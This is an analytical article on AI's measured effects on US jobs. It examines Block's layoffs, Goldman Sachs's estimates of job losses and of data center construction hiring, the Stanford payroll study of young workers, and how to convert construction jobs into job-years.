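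Dorsey explained the timing by saying he preferred "a hard, clear action now" to "a slow reduction of people toward the same outcome", according to *Jack Dorsey’s Block cuts nearly half of its staff in AI gamble*. If AI had already been doing all of the laid-off employees' work, Block would have had no need for a slow reduction. Dorsey seems to have expected AI to make the jobs unnecessary over time and decided to cut them at once.

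He gave no sign of cutting jobs to pay for AI. He told the staff that the business was strong and increasingly profitable, and Block's quarterly gross profit had risen 24% to $2.87 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Those results also count against the suspicion that he was covering up a bad year.

Block had other reasons to shrink, though. It had been restructuring since 2024 as its share price lagged, with repeated job cuts that it often tied to annual performance reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Nineteen days before the announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026), in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*, had reported a cut of up to 10% of the staff. AI tools can't have improved enough in that time to explain the increase to 40%. Dorsey may have been planning the larger cut all along, but he chose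 its size based at least partly on what he thought AI would soon be able to do.

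## Job losses that no layoff announcement records

Block cut its staff in one announcement, but a company can often shrink without an announcement by hiring less. Outsiders often hear about a hiring freeze, but a manager who decides not to replace someone rarely has to explain it publicly. A department may also ask for a new position and never get permission to advertise it, so the only record of the job is an internal request.

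Entry-level jobs are especially easy to cut by hiring fewer people. An accounting firm that takes on ten graduates a year might find that AI can do much of the checking it used to give them, and take on six instead. After three years it has hired 12 fewer junior accountants than it otherwise would have, and the graduates who would have got those jobs have no way of knowing it.

Goldman's economists think the whole US labor market now looks somewhat like this. According to Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, they wrote in their 2027 outlook that an "AI-driven layoff wave" had yet to arrive and that they expected a "low-hire, low-fire" market to last through the year. When employers lay off and hire few people, AI's effects are more likely to show up in hiring than in layoffs. Attrition also slows, because people who see few openings elsewhere tend to stay in their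 jobs.

### Comparing jobs by their exposure to AI

Economists have to estimate the number of jobs that were never created, because nobody can count them directly. They rate each occupation or industry by how much of its work AI could do, which they call its exposure, and then check whether employment grew more slowly where exposure is high.

Suppose a million people work in highly exposed occupations and another million in occupations with little exposure. Over a year, employment grows by 1% in the first group and 2% in the second. If both would have grown at the same rate without AI, the exposed group has 10,000 fewer jobs because of AI. This method has an advantage over a count of announcements because it includes jobs lost through attrition and hiring that never happened, as well as layoffs.

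The weakness of comparing employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI is the assumption that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Computer programmers and roofers differ in more than their exposure to AI, so a recession, a change in interest rates or a pandemic can affect one much more than the other. The comparison also misses anything that affects all occupations alike. If AI made goods cheaper and people spent the savings on everything from haircuts to legal advice, employment would rise in both groups and the gap would stay the same.

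### The estimate of 16,000 jobs a month

Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs Research, used exposure to estimate AI's effect on the whole US job market, in work that the bank summarized in Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026). Earlier exposure ratings had mixed up substitution and augmentation. Customer service representatives and interior designers both rank as exposed, for example, but interior designers do less structured work and have to visit sites, so AI is more likely to help them than to replace them. Peng separated the two effects in four steps:

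1. She gave each occupation a substitution score, using a measure of displacement risk from the bank's earlier research. Telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors came out with the highest risk.
2. She added an index by economists at the International Monetary Fund, which measures how far AI complements workers. A job ranks high if AI can do some of its tasks but the job still needs human judgment, creativity and dealing with people. Education workers, judges and construction managers rank near the top.
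3. She estimated how each kind of exposure had affected employment over the past year. Augmentation added about 9,000 jobs a month to payroll growth.
4. She combined the effects into a net drag of roughly 16,000 jobs a month. Substitution must therefore have cost about 25,000.

Making workers more productive can create jobs if demand grows enough. Suppose AI lets interior designers finish 25% more projects in the same time. If lower prices bring in 40% more projects, the industry needs 12% more designers, but if they bring in only 10% more, it needs 12% fewer. Peng's 9,000 is a total over many occupations, so some occupations with high augmentation scores may well have lost jobs.

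Peng also estimated that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. A drag of 16,000 jobs a month adds up to 192,000 in a year, or a little over 0.1% of the US workforce, so her two estimates roughly agree if most of the people who missed out on those jobs kept looking for work. She found that the losses fell largely on younger and less experienced workers.

She thought the true overall loss was probably smaller, because her estimates don't fully capture hiring for data center construction or the extra demand for workers as AI raises productivity and income. The construction boom could also inflate the measured loss. Electricians have little exposure to AI, so when data center contractors hire them, employment in less exposed occupations rises and the exposed ones look worse by comparison. A few thousand jobs a month is large relative to a measured loss of 16,000, though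 it would hardly matter in most studies.

### Whether the June figure includes construction

In his June article, Lichtenberg wrote that Goldman's estimate of net job losses had fallen from 16,000 a month to about 11,000, almost entirely because data center construction was adding roughly 9,000 jobs a month. But the article's caption described the 11,000 as jobs lost "in AI-affected industries", and Lichtenberg described the figure the same way in December. That phrase doesn't usually include electrical contractors, even though AI is bringing them work. If the figure covers only industries where AI is affecting office work, construction jobs can't have lowered it.

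Subtraction doesn't produce the June figure of 11,000 either, since taking 9,000 construction jobs from Peng's 16,000 leaves 7,000. If the 11,000 includes construction, the loss without it must have been about 20,000 a month, worse than in April. That is possible, and Lichtenberg wrote that the industries using AI looked worse without construction. Peng's estimate may also have already included some data center hiring, in which case the loss without construction would have grown by less.

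In July, however, Joseph Briggs, who wrote the tracker with Sarah Dong, put the loss in monthly employment growth at 10,000 to 15,000 jobs in industries such as technology, consulting and graphic design, according to The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026). That range includes 11,000, and none of these industries builds data centers.

Although it isn't clear from Goldman's public pages, the 11,000 figure probably doesn't subtract construction job gains. In that case, it describes a group of industries, while Peng's 16,000 came from comparing occupations across the economy. The fall from 16,000 to 11,000 may reflect the change of method, so it is weak evidence that AI was eliminating fewer jobs by June. If the figure does subtract construction gains, AI was eliminating about 20,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, rather than about 11,000.

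By coincidence, Goldman has published two figures of about 9,000 jobs a month. Dong and Briggs's figure is for data center construction jobs, while Peng's is for jobs in occupations where AI makes workers more productive. Peng had already subtracted her 9,000 to reach 16,000, so subtracting them again would count them twice. The two groups may overlap slightly, since construction managers work on data center sites and their occupation ranks high for augmentation by AI.

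### The drag and the layoff count on one scale

Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI over 42 months, or about 5,000 a month. Peng estimates that the US lost nearly as many jobs to AI, 192,000, in a single year.

Layoffs were much rarer in the early years, though, so it is fairer to compare similar periods. Peng's year ended around April 2026. Challenger counted 103,971 AI-attributed layoffs from January 2025 through that April, a period about four months longer. That is still only a little over half of Peng's estimate of net job losses, and about a third of the 300,000 jobs that substitution would have eliminated in a year at 25,000 a month.

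The layoff count has since caught up, growing by an average of 12,000 a month from May through October, slightly more than the June drag of 11,000. Unannounced losses may have continued even so. Many people who lose their jobs soon find others, which lowers the drag but not the layoff count, and some announced cuts are years away.

Adding the two figures would not give a correct total, because some job losses would be counted twice. If an insurer lays off 500 claims clerks because of AI, the layoff count includes them, and an exposure comparison also picks up the resulting fall in employment among claims clerks.

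A drag of this size is hard to see in the official job numbers. In its November report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs, more than twice what Peng's drag would total over two months.

### Young workers in payroll records

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups, using ratings of how easily a language model could automate their tasks.

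They found no sign of widespread job losses. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, through June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the two most exposed groups at the start, there were 89 at the end, compared with 110 if employment had kept pace with the other groups. This shortfall of 19% was up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

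In the payroll records, young workers left exposed jobs less often than before, and their departure rate fell at least as much as in less exposed jobs. The difference in employment came from hiring, which weakened more for exposed young workers after 2022, so a layoff count would have missed most of it.

The economists also compared occupations by how people used AI. They used records of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to separate requests that hand a task over to AI from requests for help with it. Young people's employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where handing tasks over was more common by one standard deviation (roughly how far a typical occupation is from the average). For workers over 50, the difference was less than one point. Young workers' employment showed no similar decline in occupations where people mostly used AI for help.

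The 19% measures how far young people's employment in more exposed jobs fell behind their employment in less exposed ones, so it isn't an estimate of jobs lost. Suppose 100 young people work in office jobs and 100 in other jobs. If ten can't find office work and take other jobs instead, the groups become 90 and 110, and the first is 18% behind the second although everyone is still working. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only about 2%, which is consistent with such moves. But young people's employment in less exposed occupations grew about as fast as older workers' did, so there's little sign that displaced graduates were crowding into them.

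The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households, the gap was 2.2 points, small enough to be due to chance. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their findings, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) traced most of the difference between the two sources to education, health care and public administration, and some of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

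This affects any conversion of the Stanford result into a number of jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them had jobs in the two most exposed groups. A shortfall of 21 jobs per 100 among those exposed young workers is at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Nationally, that would be close to 2 million jobs, far more than Peng's estimate would suggest even if the drag she estimates had begun in 2022. If the true gap is closer to the one in the national survey, most of the conflict between the two estimates disappears.

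### Missing office jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, took a simpler approach. It extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present and compared the result with actual employment. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the US has 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million the trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

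The researchers concluded that companies were never hiring these workers, rather than laying them off. A shortfall against a trend can't show that by itself, since layoffs would have the same effect. Their figures on job advertisements are better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it barely changed. The decline is modest. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of postings, they would now make up 18.4% to 19.4%.

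The 1.5 million missing jobs can't all be attributed to AI. If the whole shortfall had opened since April 2023, it would have grown by about 36,000 jobs a month, more than twice Peng's net drag. The method doesn't compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so it includes everything that has held back office employment since 2019. The researchers named higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

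Goldman's economists also compared employment with its trend in a note of 19 August 2026, but did so for several countries. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026) reports that job openings had grown more slowly since the second half of 2022 in industries more exposed to automation by AI, especially in Germany, Australia and the US. Employment in software publishing, advertising and management consulting had fallen sharply below trend. Call center employment had fallen furthest, to 39% below trend in the US, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany.

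The comparison across countries makes purely American explanations less likely. A change in US tax law or bad management at American technology companies wouldn't eliminate call center jobs in Germany. But call center work can also move to countries with lower wages, and companies in all three places had reason to move it before AI could handle calls. The starting date is also a problem for the AI explanation, because the second half of 2022 began five months before ChatGPT came out, when companies in many countries were already cutting back after the pandemic.

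### Interest rates, overhiring, tariffs and other explanations

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so economists have trouble separating the effects of higher rates from those of AI by timing alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate them by comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates, education levels, or amounts of remote work. The table shows the gap in young workers' employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, from November 2022 to June 2026, using firms that appear in ADP's records from 2018 onward.

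| What the economists held constant | Gap for ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with college degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (could be chance) |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the gap. Higher rates should have narrowed it, because construction and the other occupations they hurt most tend to have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from the years before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the end of low rates affected software companies.

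Adjusting for education makes the most difference, cutting the gap in half. The pandemic disrupted schooling, and employers may have become less eager to hire recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is also good at the written, formal knowledge that people learn in college, so comparing only occupations with similar education may remove part of AI's effect. The authors treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

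Whether remote work explains the weaker hiring of junior staff is less settled. The economists Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring shrank considerably once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as ADP's records allowed, and the link held up. The results may differ because of the data or because of how each team defined junior staff.

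Overhiring explains part of the decline, and payroll records going back to 2018 suggest roughly how much. In mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations was about 13 points higher, relative to the least exposed, than in 2018 and 2019. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic gains by late 2022. The other 17 came later, after a correction of overhiring would have been expected to stop. The result also holds without technology companies, which had some of the best-known hiring sprees.

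This argument supports the Burning Glass figures less. If April 2023 was near the top of the hiring boom, companies would have cut some of the 700,000 jobs lost since then anyway. The Burning Glass Institute's earlier summary, *Axios Macro* (2026), dated the losses in the main white-collar industries to late 2022 and listed the correction of overhiring first among the causes.

That date also rules out the 2025 tariffs as the original cause. They could have added to the weakness since, because companies facing higher costs may hire less, and Goldman's Ronnie Walker found larger cuts in job openings at companies that often mentioned tariffs. But tariffs most directly affect companies that make or import goods, where fewer jobs are exposed to AI, so like interest rates, they could be making the gap look smaller. None of the estimates here separates the effect of tariffs from that of AI.

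### How far the studies disagree

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reviewed the existing research in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and judged AI's effects on the labor market so far to be "small and somewhat mixed". They accepted that AI was having some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations.

This is compatible with Peng's estimate of a loss of about 0.1% of jobs in a year, which she called modest. It is also compatible with the Stanford finding that overall employment has held up. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* similarly concluded that the overall effect is probably small, but that AI may explain some of the trouble new graduates are having.

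Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* goes further, calling the evidence inconclusive and claims about harm to particular groups premature. That puts it at odds with anyone who attributes the 19% gap to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stop short of doing so. They describe their results as early indicators and say they can't tell how much of the gap AI caused. The strongest points in favor of AI as the cause are that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and that it is concentrated among young people in jobs where AI takes over tasks. The strongest point against is the national survey, because a large effect on young workers should show up there too.

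The Stanford and Burning Glass results conflict more directly. Stanford found that employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 4%, while Burning Glass found that white-collar employment fell by about 2% from April 2023. The two cover different jobs and dates, but the choice of firms probably matters too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford followed only firms that stayed in the sample throughout, and surviving firms tend to grow faster than the rest.

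Timing may also explain some of the disagreement. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026. According to Wilkins, Goldman wrote in a late October memo that AI's effect on jobs had spread from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. By the December tracker, Goldman had found a statistically significant link between higher AI adoption and weaker payroll growth across industries outside manufacturing. Unemployment among young technology workers had also risen above the rate for all technology workers, though that gap could close again, as it had by the May edition.

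## How the 319,000 construction jobs are estimated

Dong and Briggs estimate Goldman's construction figure by comparing the industries that the data center boom should affect most with the rest of construction. The studies of office jobs use the same kind of comparison.

Goldman Sachs has to estimate the number because nobody counts the people who build data centers. Official job figures group contractors by the kind of work they do, not by what they build. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Specialty Trade Contractors* defines one such group as firms that do work such as pouring concrete, plumbing and electrical work, which is much the same on any building site. If an electrical contractor with 200 employees wired a data center this year and a hospital next year, the bureau would count the same 200 jobs in the same category both years.

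In June, Lichtenberg described the exposed industries as electrical contractors, heating and cooling specialists, and companies that build utilities and commercial buildings. Goldman hasn't made the full list public. These are big industries with many customers besides data centers. Electrical contractors alone had 1.119 million employees in December 2025, according to YCharts' *US Construction, Electrical Contractors Employees*, which republishes the official figures.

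### Actual jobs minus expected jobs

Goldman's public pages give no formula. The simplest calculation that fits Lichtenberg's description is:

Above-trend jobs = actual jobs in exposed industries − expected jobs

Expected jobs = jobs in exposed industries at the start × (all construction jobs now ÷ all construction jobs at the start)

The second line is the counterfactual, in which the exposed industries grow exactly as fast as construction as a whole.

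Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the exposed industries have grown from 2 million jobs in January 2022 to 2.5 million now, while all construction has grown by 12%, from 7.5 million jobs to 8.4 million. If the exposed industries had also grown by 12%, they would have 2.24 million jobs, so the above-trend figure is 260,000. The other 240,000 jobs they added count as ordinary growth.

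The table changes one thing at a time, still with invented numbers.

| What changes | Expected jobs | Above-trend jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (January 2022 start, all construction as the trend) | 2,240,000 | 260,000 |
| The count starts in December 2022 | 2,310,000 | 190,000 |
| The trend comes from the rest of construction only | about 2,145,000 | about 355,000 |
| The trend comes from the exposed industries' own earlier growth | 2,300,000 | 200,000 |
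| The list gains an industry that grew from 500,000 jobs to 600,000 | 2,800,000 | 300,000 |
| Home builders cut 300,000 jobs | 2,160,000 | 340,000 |

Goldman gives only the starting year, so the estimate depends on which month is used. A December start assumes that the exposed industries had 2.2 million jobs by then and all construction had 8 million. On those figures, the exposed industries had already grown faster than the rest of construction during 2022, and a count that starts in December excludes that extra growth.

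The exposed industries are part of construction, so their hiring raises the trend that Goldman subtracts. In the example, the rest of construction grew by only about 7%, and using that as the trend adds about 95,000 jobs to the estimate. If Goldman uses all construction, as Lichtenberg's wording suggests, this makes its estimate somewhat too low.

A researcher could also ignore other builders and extend the exposed industries' own growth trend from before 2022. In the example, the assumed result is 15% growth by now. This method keeps home building from dragging the trend down, but it depends on a forecast that gets harder to defend each year.

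Home builders matter most for interpreting the recent figures, because their job cuts can raise the estimate even if no electricians are hired. If home builders cut 300,000 jobs, total construction employment falls to 8.1 million, the trend falls with it, and the estimate rises by 80,000.

Economists use a similar method to estimate how much computer spending is due to AI. They extend the trend from before 2023 and treat anything above it as part of the AI buildout. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that such estimates may become less reliable over time as unrelated trends get mixed in with the effect of AI. Goldman's construction estimate could by now include about four years of such trends.

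### Factories, power lines and hospitals

The 319,000 also includes the effect of anything else that makes the exposed industries grow faster than construction as a whole. The most likely candidates are other large buildings with a lot of electrical and cooling equipment. The Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) shows which kinds of private building have been growing. The figures below are annual rates, adjusted for the season but not for inflation.

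| Private construction spending | September 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices, including data centers | $104.4 billion | $115.2 billion | $145.6 billion | +39.5% |
| Power | $153.1 billion | $158.6 billion | $171.7 billion | +12.1% |
| Factories | $203.7 billion | $171.4 billion | $167.2 billion | −17.9% |
| Health care | $58.7 billion | $56.4 billion | $57.7 billion | −1.7% |
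| Housing | $931.2 billion | $874.7 billion | $848.8 billion | −8.9% |

Chip factories need many of the same electricians and cooling contractors as data centers. Congress began subsidizing chip factories through the CHIPS Act in 2022, the year Goldman's count starts. Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors, has since described the largest of these projects as winding down, according to Construction Business Owner. But companies were still spending more on factories in September than on offices and data centers combined, so some of the 319,000 jobs could easily be in factory construction. Factories are less likely to explain the recent rise in the estimate, because spending on them has been falling.

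Power construction is harder to classify because the official figures don't separate work on new lines to data centers from replacing old lines or connecting new homes. It seems fair to include the people who build a new line to a data center, since that line exists because of AI. Hospitals probably contribute little to the recent rise, because spending on health care buildings has hardly changed.

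The Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026) attributes demand to data centers, power and factories together. Baton Rouge, Louisiana, had the fastest growth in construction jobs of any metropolitan area. A large AI data center is being built nearby in St. Francisville, but the region is also a petrochemical hub, and a count of its construction jobs can't show how many come from each industry.

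### Workers the estimate misses

Goldman's construction figure leaves out the factory workers who make transformers, switchgear and cooling units, because they work in manufacturing. Their jobs depend on data centers as much as the jobs of the people who install the equipment. In *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market* (2026), the newsletter writer Conor Sen looks at both sectors and finds essentially all of this year's net job growth in four industries linked to data centers and utilities. Three are in construction, and the fourth makes electrical equipment and appliances.

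The official figures also classify each workplace by its main activity, as Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) explains. So if a temporary staffing agency sends an electrician to a data center site, the electrician counts as an employee of the agency and is not included in construction employment.

The estimate also misses workers who move to data centers from other projects. If an electrical contractor moves 50 people from an office tower to a data center, its payroll stays the same and so does the above-trend figure. The number of people building data centers could be well above or below 319,000, even if Goldman calculated its figure correctly.

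### Data center construction spending

Spending data measure the boom more directly, because the Census Bureau tracks data centers separately within office construction. This series covers the buildings but not the computers inside them, which cost more and appear in other statistics.

Growth in data center spending was slowing in 2025 but accelerated sharply in 2026. Spending in the first ten months of 2025 was 32% higher than a year earlier (Fortune, 2026), but October spending was only 18.4% higher (The Real Deal, *Data center spending surges as AI demand reshapes construction*, 2026). Associated Builders and Contractors calculated that spending grew at an annualized rate of 149% from March through August 2026 (Construction Executive). From May through September the rate was 217%, and spending rose 8.6% in September alone (Obando, *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending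 positive in September*, Construction Dive, 2026).

An annualized rate is the growth that would result if a few months' pace continued for a year. The 217% corresponds to a rise of about 47% in four months, which is still very large. Data center spending jumped again in October (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*).

These growth rates also give a rough estimate of how much companies were spending on data centers. Private office construction rose by $7.5 billion from August to September. If data centers accounted for the whole increase, and their spending grew by 8.6%, it reached an annual rate of about $95 billion in September. The four-month growth rate gives the same figure for September and about $65 billion for May.

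The ratio of construction spending to jobs gives a crude check on Goldman's number. Spending on all construction ran at an annual rate of $2,186 billion in September, and the industry has about 8.37 million jobs, or one for every $261,000. At that ratio, data center construction would have supported about 250,000 jobs in May and 365,000 in September. Goldman's estimates were 212,000 in late May and 319,000 in December.

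The method is too rough to expect such a close match. Data centers contain a lot of expensive electrical and cooling equipment, so each dollar spent on one probably pays for less labor than a dollar spent on a house. The calculation also covers everyone building data centers, while Goldman's figure covers only jobs above trend since 2022. Still, the calculation suggests that 319,000 is the right order of magnitude and that a rise of about 100,000 since the spring is possible.

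Higher prices can explain only a small part of the growth in spending. The cost of materials and other inputs for new construction, not counting labor, rose 7.2% in the year to July, according to KPMG's *Construction spending sinks overall* (2026).

The number of projects provides another rough check on the estimate. The ITIF (2026) commentary, from a technology policy research group, reported more than 400 data centers under development, each able to employ thousands of construction workers. Dividing 319,000 by 400 gives about 800 workers per project. That seems reasonable, since some projects had probably not broken ground and few sites are at peak employment at any one time.

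No other estimate measures quite the same thing as Goldman's. The American Edge Project expects the data center boom to create roughly 4.7 million temporary construction jobs, a figure Lichtenberg quoted in June. That is more than half of all construction jobs in the country, so it must be a total of jobs held at different times over the whole boom.

### From 216,000 to 319,000

Goldman Sachs's estimate fell from 216,000 in March to 212,000 in late May, then rose to 319,000 in December. The increase of 107,000 over those six months averages almost 18,000 jobs a month, about twice the spring pace of about 9,000. Lichtenberg reported the May and December totals but gave no reason for the jump, and Goldman's public pages don't explain it.

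The May figure was oddly low. If the March figure covered jobs through February, growth of 9,000 jobs a month would have brought the total to about 234,000 by April and 288,000 by October. Measuring from March instead of May reduces the unexplained part of the increase from 53,000 jobs to 31,000.

The surge in spending since the spring is good evidence that contractors hired faster. Nonresidential contractors added nearly 20,000 jobs in June, according to Engineering News-Record's *Nonresidential Contractors Added Nearly 20K Jobs in June*. In October they added 13,300 while construction as a whole lost 3,000, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026), so residential builders must have lost about 16,300.

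That combination raises the estimate in two ways. Suppose the exposed industries make up half of construction and did all of October's nonresidential hiring. Their lead over the trend would have grown by about 14,800 jobs: the 13,300 they added, plus 1,500 because the trend fell. Six months like that would add about 89,000 jobs. That is fairly close to 107,000, though the calculation is generous because nonresidential construction includes people who build highways and bridges.

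The figures are less encouraging for nonresidential specialty trade contractors, who do much of the electrical and cooling work in data centers. They added 7,900 jobs in October and 8,800 in November. That is about the pace Goldman reported in the spring, so hiring doesn't appear to have doubled. It is also only a little faster than the roughly 6,000 jobs a month they added between August 2024 and early 2026, for a total of 95,000.

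Employment at nonresidential specialty trade contractors grew by 86,000 from May through September, according to *All Employees, Nonresidential Specialty Trade Contractors*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. But the series isn't seasonally adjusted, and contractors hire every summer. Their employment was already slipping by September.

Electrical contractors, the trade most closely tied to data centers, gained only about 15,000 jobs in 2025, which is another reason to doubt the estimate. Construction employment as a whole was flat that year. The monthly changes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Summary table B. Establishment data, seasonally adjusted* add up to a loss of 1,000 jobs. Nearly all of the 15,000 would therefore count as above trend, but that is only 1,250 a month. Either other trades account for most of Goldman's estimate, or electrical contractors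 hired much faster in other years.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) revises each month's job figures twice over the following two months as more employers report, and the changes can be large. Its October report raised the combined total for August and September by 84,000 jobs across all industries, and its November report lowered the total for September and October by 78,000. Construction barely changed in the November revision. The first published figures for September, October and November add up to a gain of 16,000 construction jobs, and the bureau now puts the gain at 18,000.

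A larger correction comes once a year, with the January report. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) introduced the latest one on 11 February, before Goldman published any of its three figures, so the correction can't explain why the estimate jumped between May and December. It might explain why the estimate fell slightly from March to May, if Goldman calculated the 216,000 before the correction and kept quoting it afterwards.

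Goldman may also have changed its method, by using a different list of industries, starting month or trend. In the invented example, adding one fast-growing industry raised the estimate by 40,000, which would cover most of the gap here. Public information doesn't show whether Goldman made such a change.

No source establishes what caused the increase of 107,000. Faster hiring over the summer and job losses in home building probably explain most of it, because spending on data centers rose sharply over the same months. Some of the increase may exist only because home builders were shrinking, so it would be a mistake to count all 107,000 as new data center jobs.

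### The November 2026 jobs report

Three days after Goldman published its estimate, official figures showed that US employers cut 6,000 jobs overall in November, although the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Nonresidential specialty trade contractors added 8,800 jobs, without which the national loss would have been 14,800. Construction as a whole added 8,000, so the rest of the industry lost about 800. Manufacturers of fabricated metals, computers and electronics added 6,500, and some of those jobs probably involve making equipment for data centers. Ariane Curtis, an economist at the research firm Capital Economics, called jobs related to the data center build-out the one continuing "bright spot".

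Lichtenberg saw the same split in the report as in Goldman's two numbers, with AI creating construction work while companies slowly replace office workers. The construction half fits, but November's net job loss had little to do with offices. Leisure and hospitality lost the most jobs, 31,000, and Soto and colleagues class it among the industries least exposed to AI. Professional and business services, one of the most exposed, gained 17,000. The information sector has declined slowly, losing 109,000 jobs over the past year, but it gained 1,000 in November.

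A monthly change of 8,800 is also small for these statistics. Construction as a whole gained 11,000 jobs in September, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026), but the Bureau of Labor Statistics described employment in every major industry as little changed that month because a gain of that size is within the survey's margin of error. The November figure is more convincing as part of a run of gains. Private nonresidential spending outside data centers fell 7.9% over the year to June, according to Metal Construction News' *Data center boom masks 7.9% decline in private nonresidential construction spending*, so these contractors probably kept hiring because of data centers or power projects.

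## How long the construction jobs last and how many are additional

An electrician who started building a data center in November will probably have to leave within a year or two, because the work ends when the building opens. A technician who maintains its computers can stay as long as the center runs. Payroll employment counts each of them as one job, so how much work the 319,000 jobs in Goldman Sachs's estimate provide depends on how long they last.

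Economists compare short and long jobs by converting them to job-years. *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025), a study by the economic consulting firm The Perryman Group, defines a job-year as one person's work for one year, or the work of several people for parts of a year.

George Mason University (2026) published typical figures for Virginia, the state with the most data centers. A building takes about 12 to 18 months to construct, and a busy site employs up to about 1,500 people. A finished 250,000-square-foot facility needs a staff of about 50, roughly half of them contract workers. One thousand builders working for 18 months put in 1,500 job-years, which a staff of 50 would take 30 years to match.

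Lightcast (2026), the labor market analytics firm, found similar ratios when it reviewed several economic reports, with construction crews of 1,000 to 10,000 and permanent staffs of 50 to 400. Skinner (2026) reports in *How many jobs do data centers create?* that companies often add the two numbers together when they propose a project. A town may therefore hear "thousands of jobs" when fewer than a tenth of them are permanent.

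### One campus from groundbreaking to operation

The best-documented large project is in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe is building the first campus of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. Data Center Dynamics reported that Crusoe started on two buildings in June 2024 and later added six more, for a total of about four million square feet.

More than 1,000 construction workers were at Crusoe's data center site in Abilene, Texas, in January 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). By November, 7,000 people were coming to the site every day, according to a Crusoe post quoted in w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers by satellite, estimated that four of the eight buildings were running by spring 2026 and projected that Crusoe would finish the rest in the third quarter. Work was continuing in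 August, when Hunt and McAfee (2026) reported from Abilene in *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*.

Nobody has published a monthly count of the crew, but these figures are enough for a rough conversion. The table assumes that the crew grew steadily between the known dates, stayed at 7,000 until March 2026 and then shrank steadily to zero by the end of September.

| Period | Months | Average crew | Job-years |
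|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 to January 2025 | 7 | 500 | about 290 |
| January to November 2025 | 10 | 4,000 | about 3,330 |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | 4 | 7,000 | about 2,330 |
| March to September 2026 | 6 | 3,500 | 1,750 |
| Total | 27 | about 3,400 | about 7,700 |

The last row of dates is the least certain. If Crusoe kept all 7,000 people until the end of September, the total would be about 9,450.

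Oracle (2026), a partner in Stargate, wrote in March that more than 8,000 construction workers had supported the project so far. On the assumptions above, they had put in about 5,950 job-years by then. "8,000 construction jobs" would be a fair description of the project, but those jobs had averaged less than nine months of work each.

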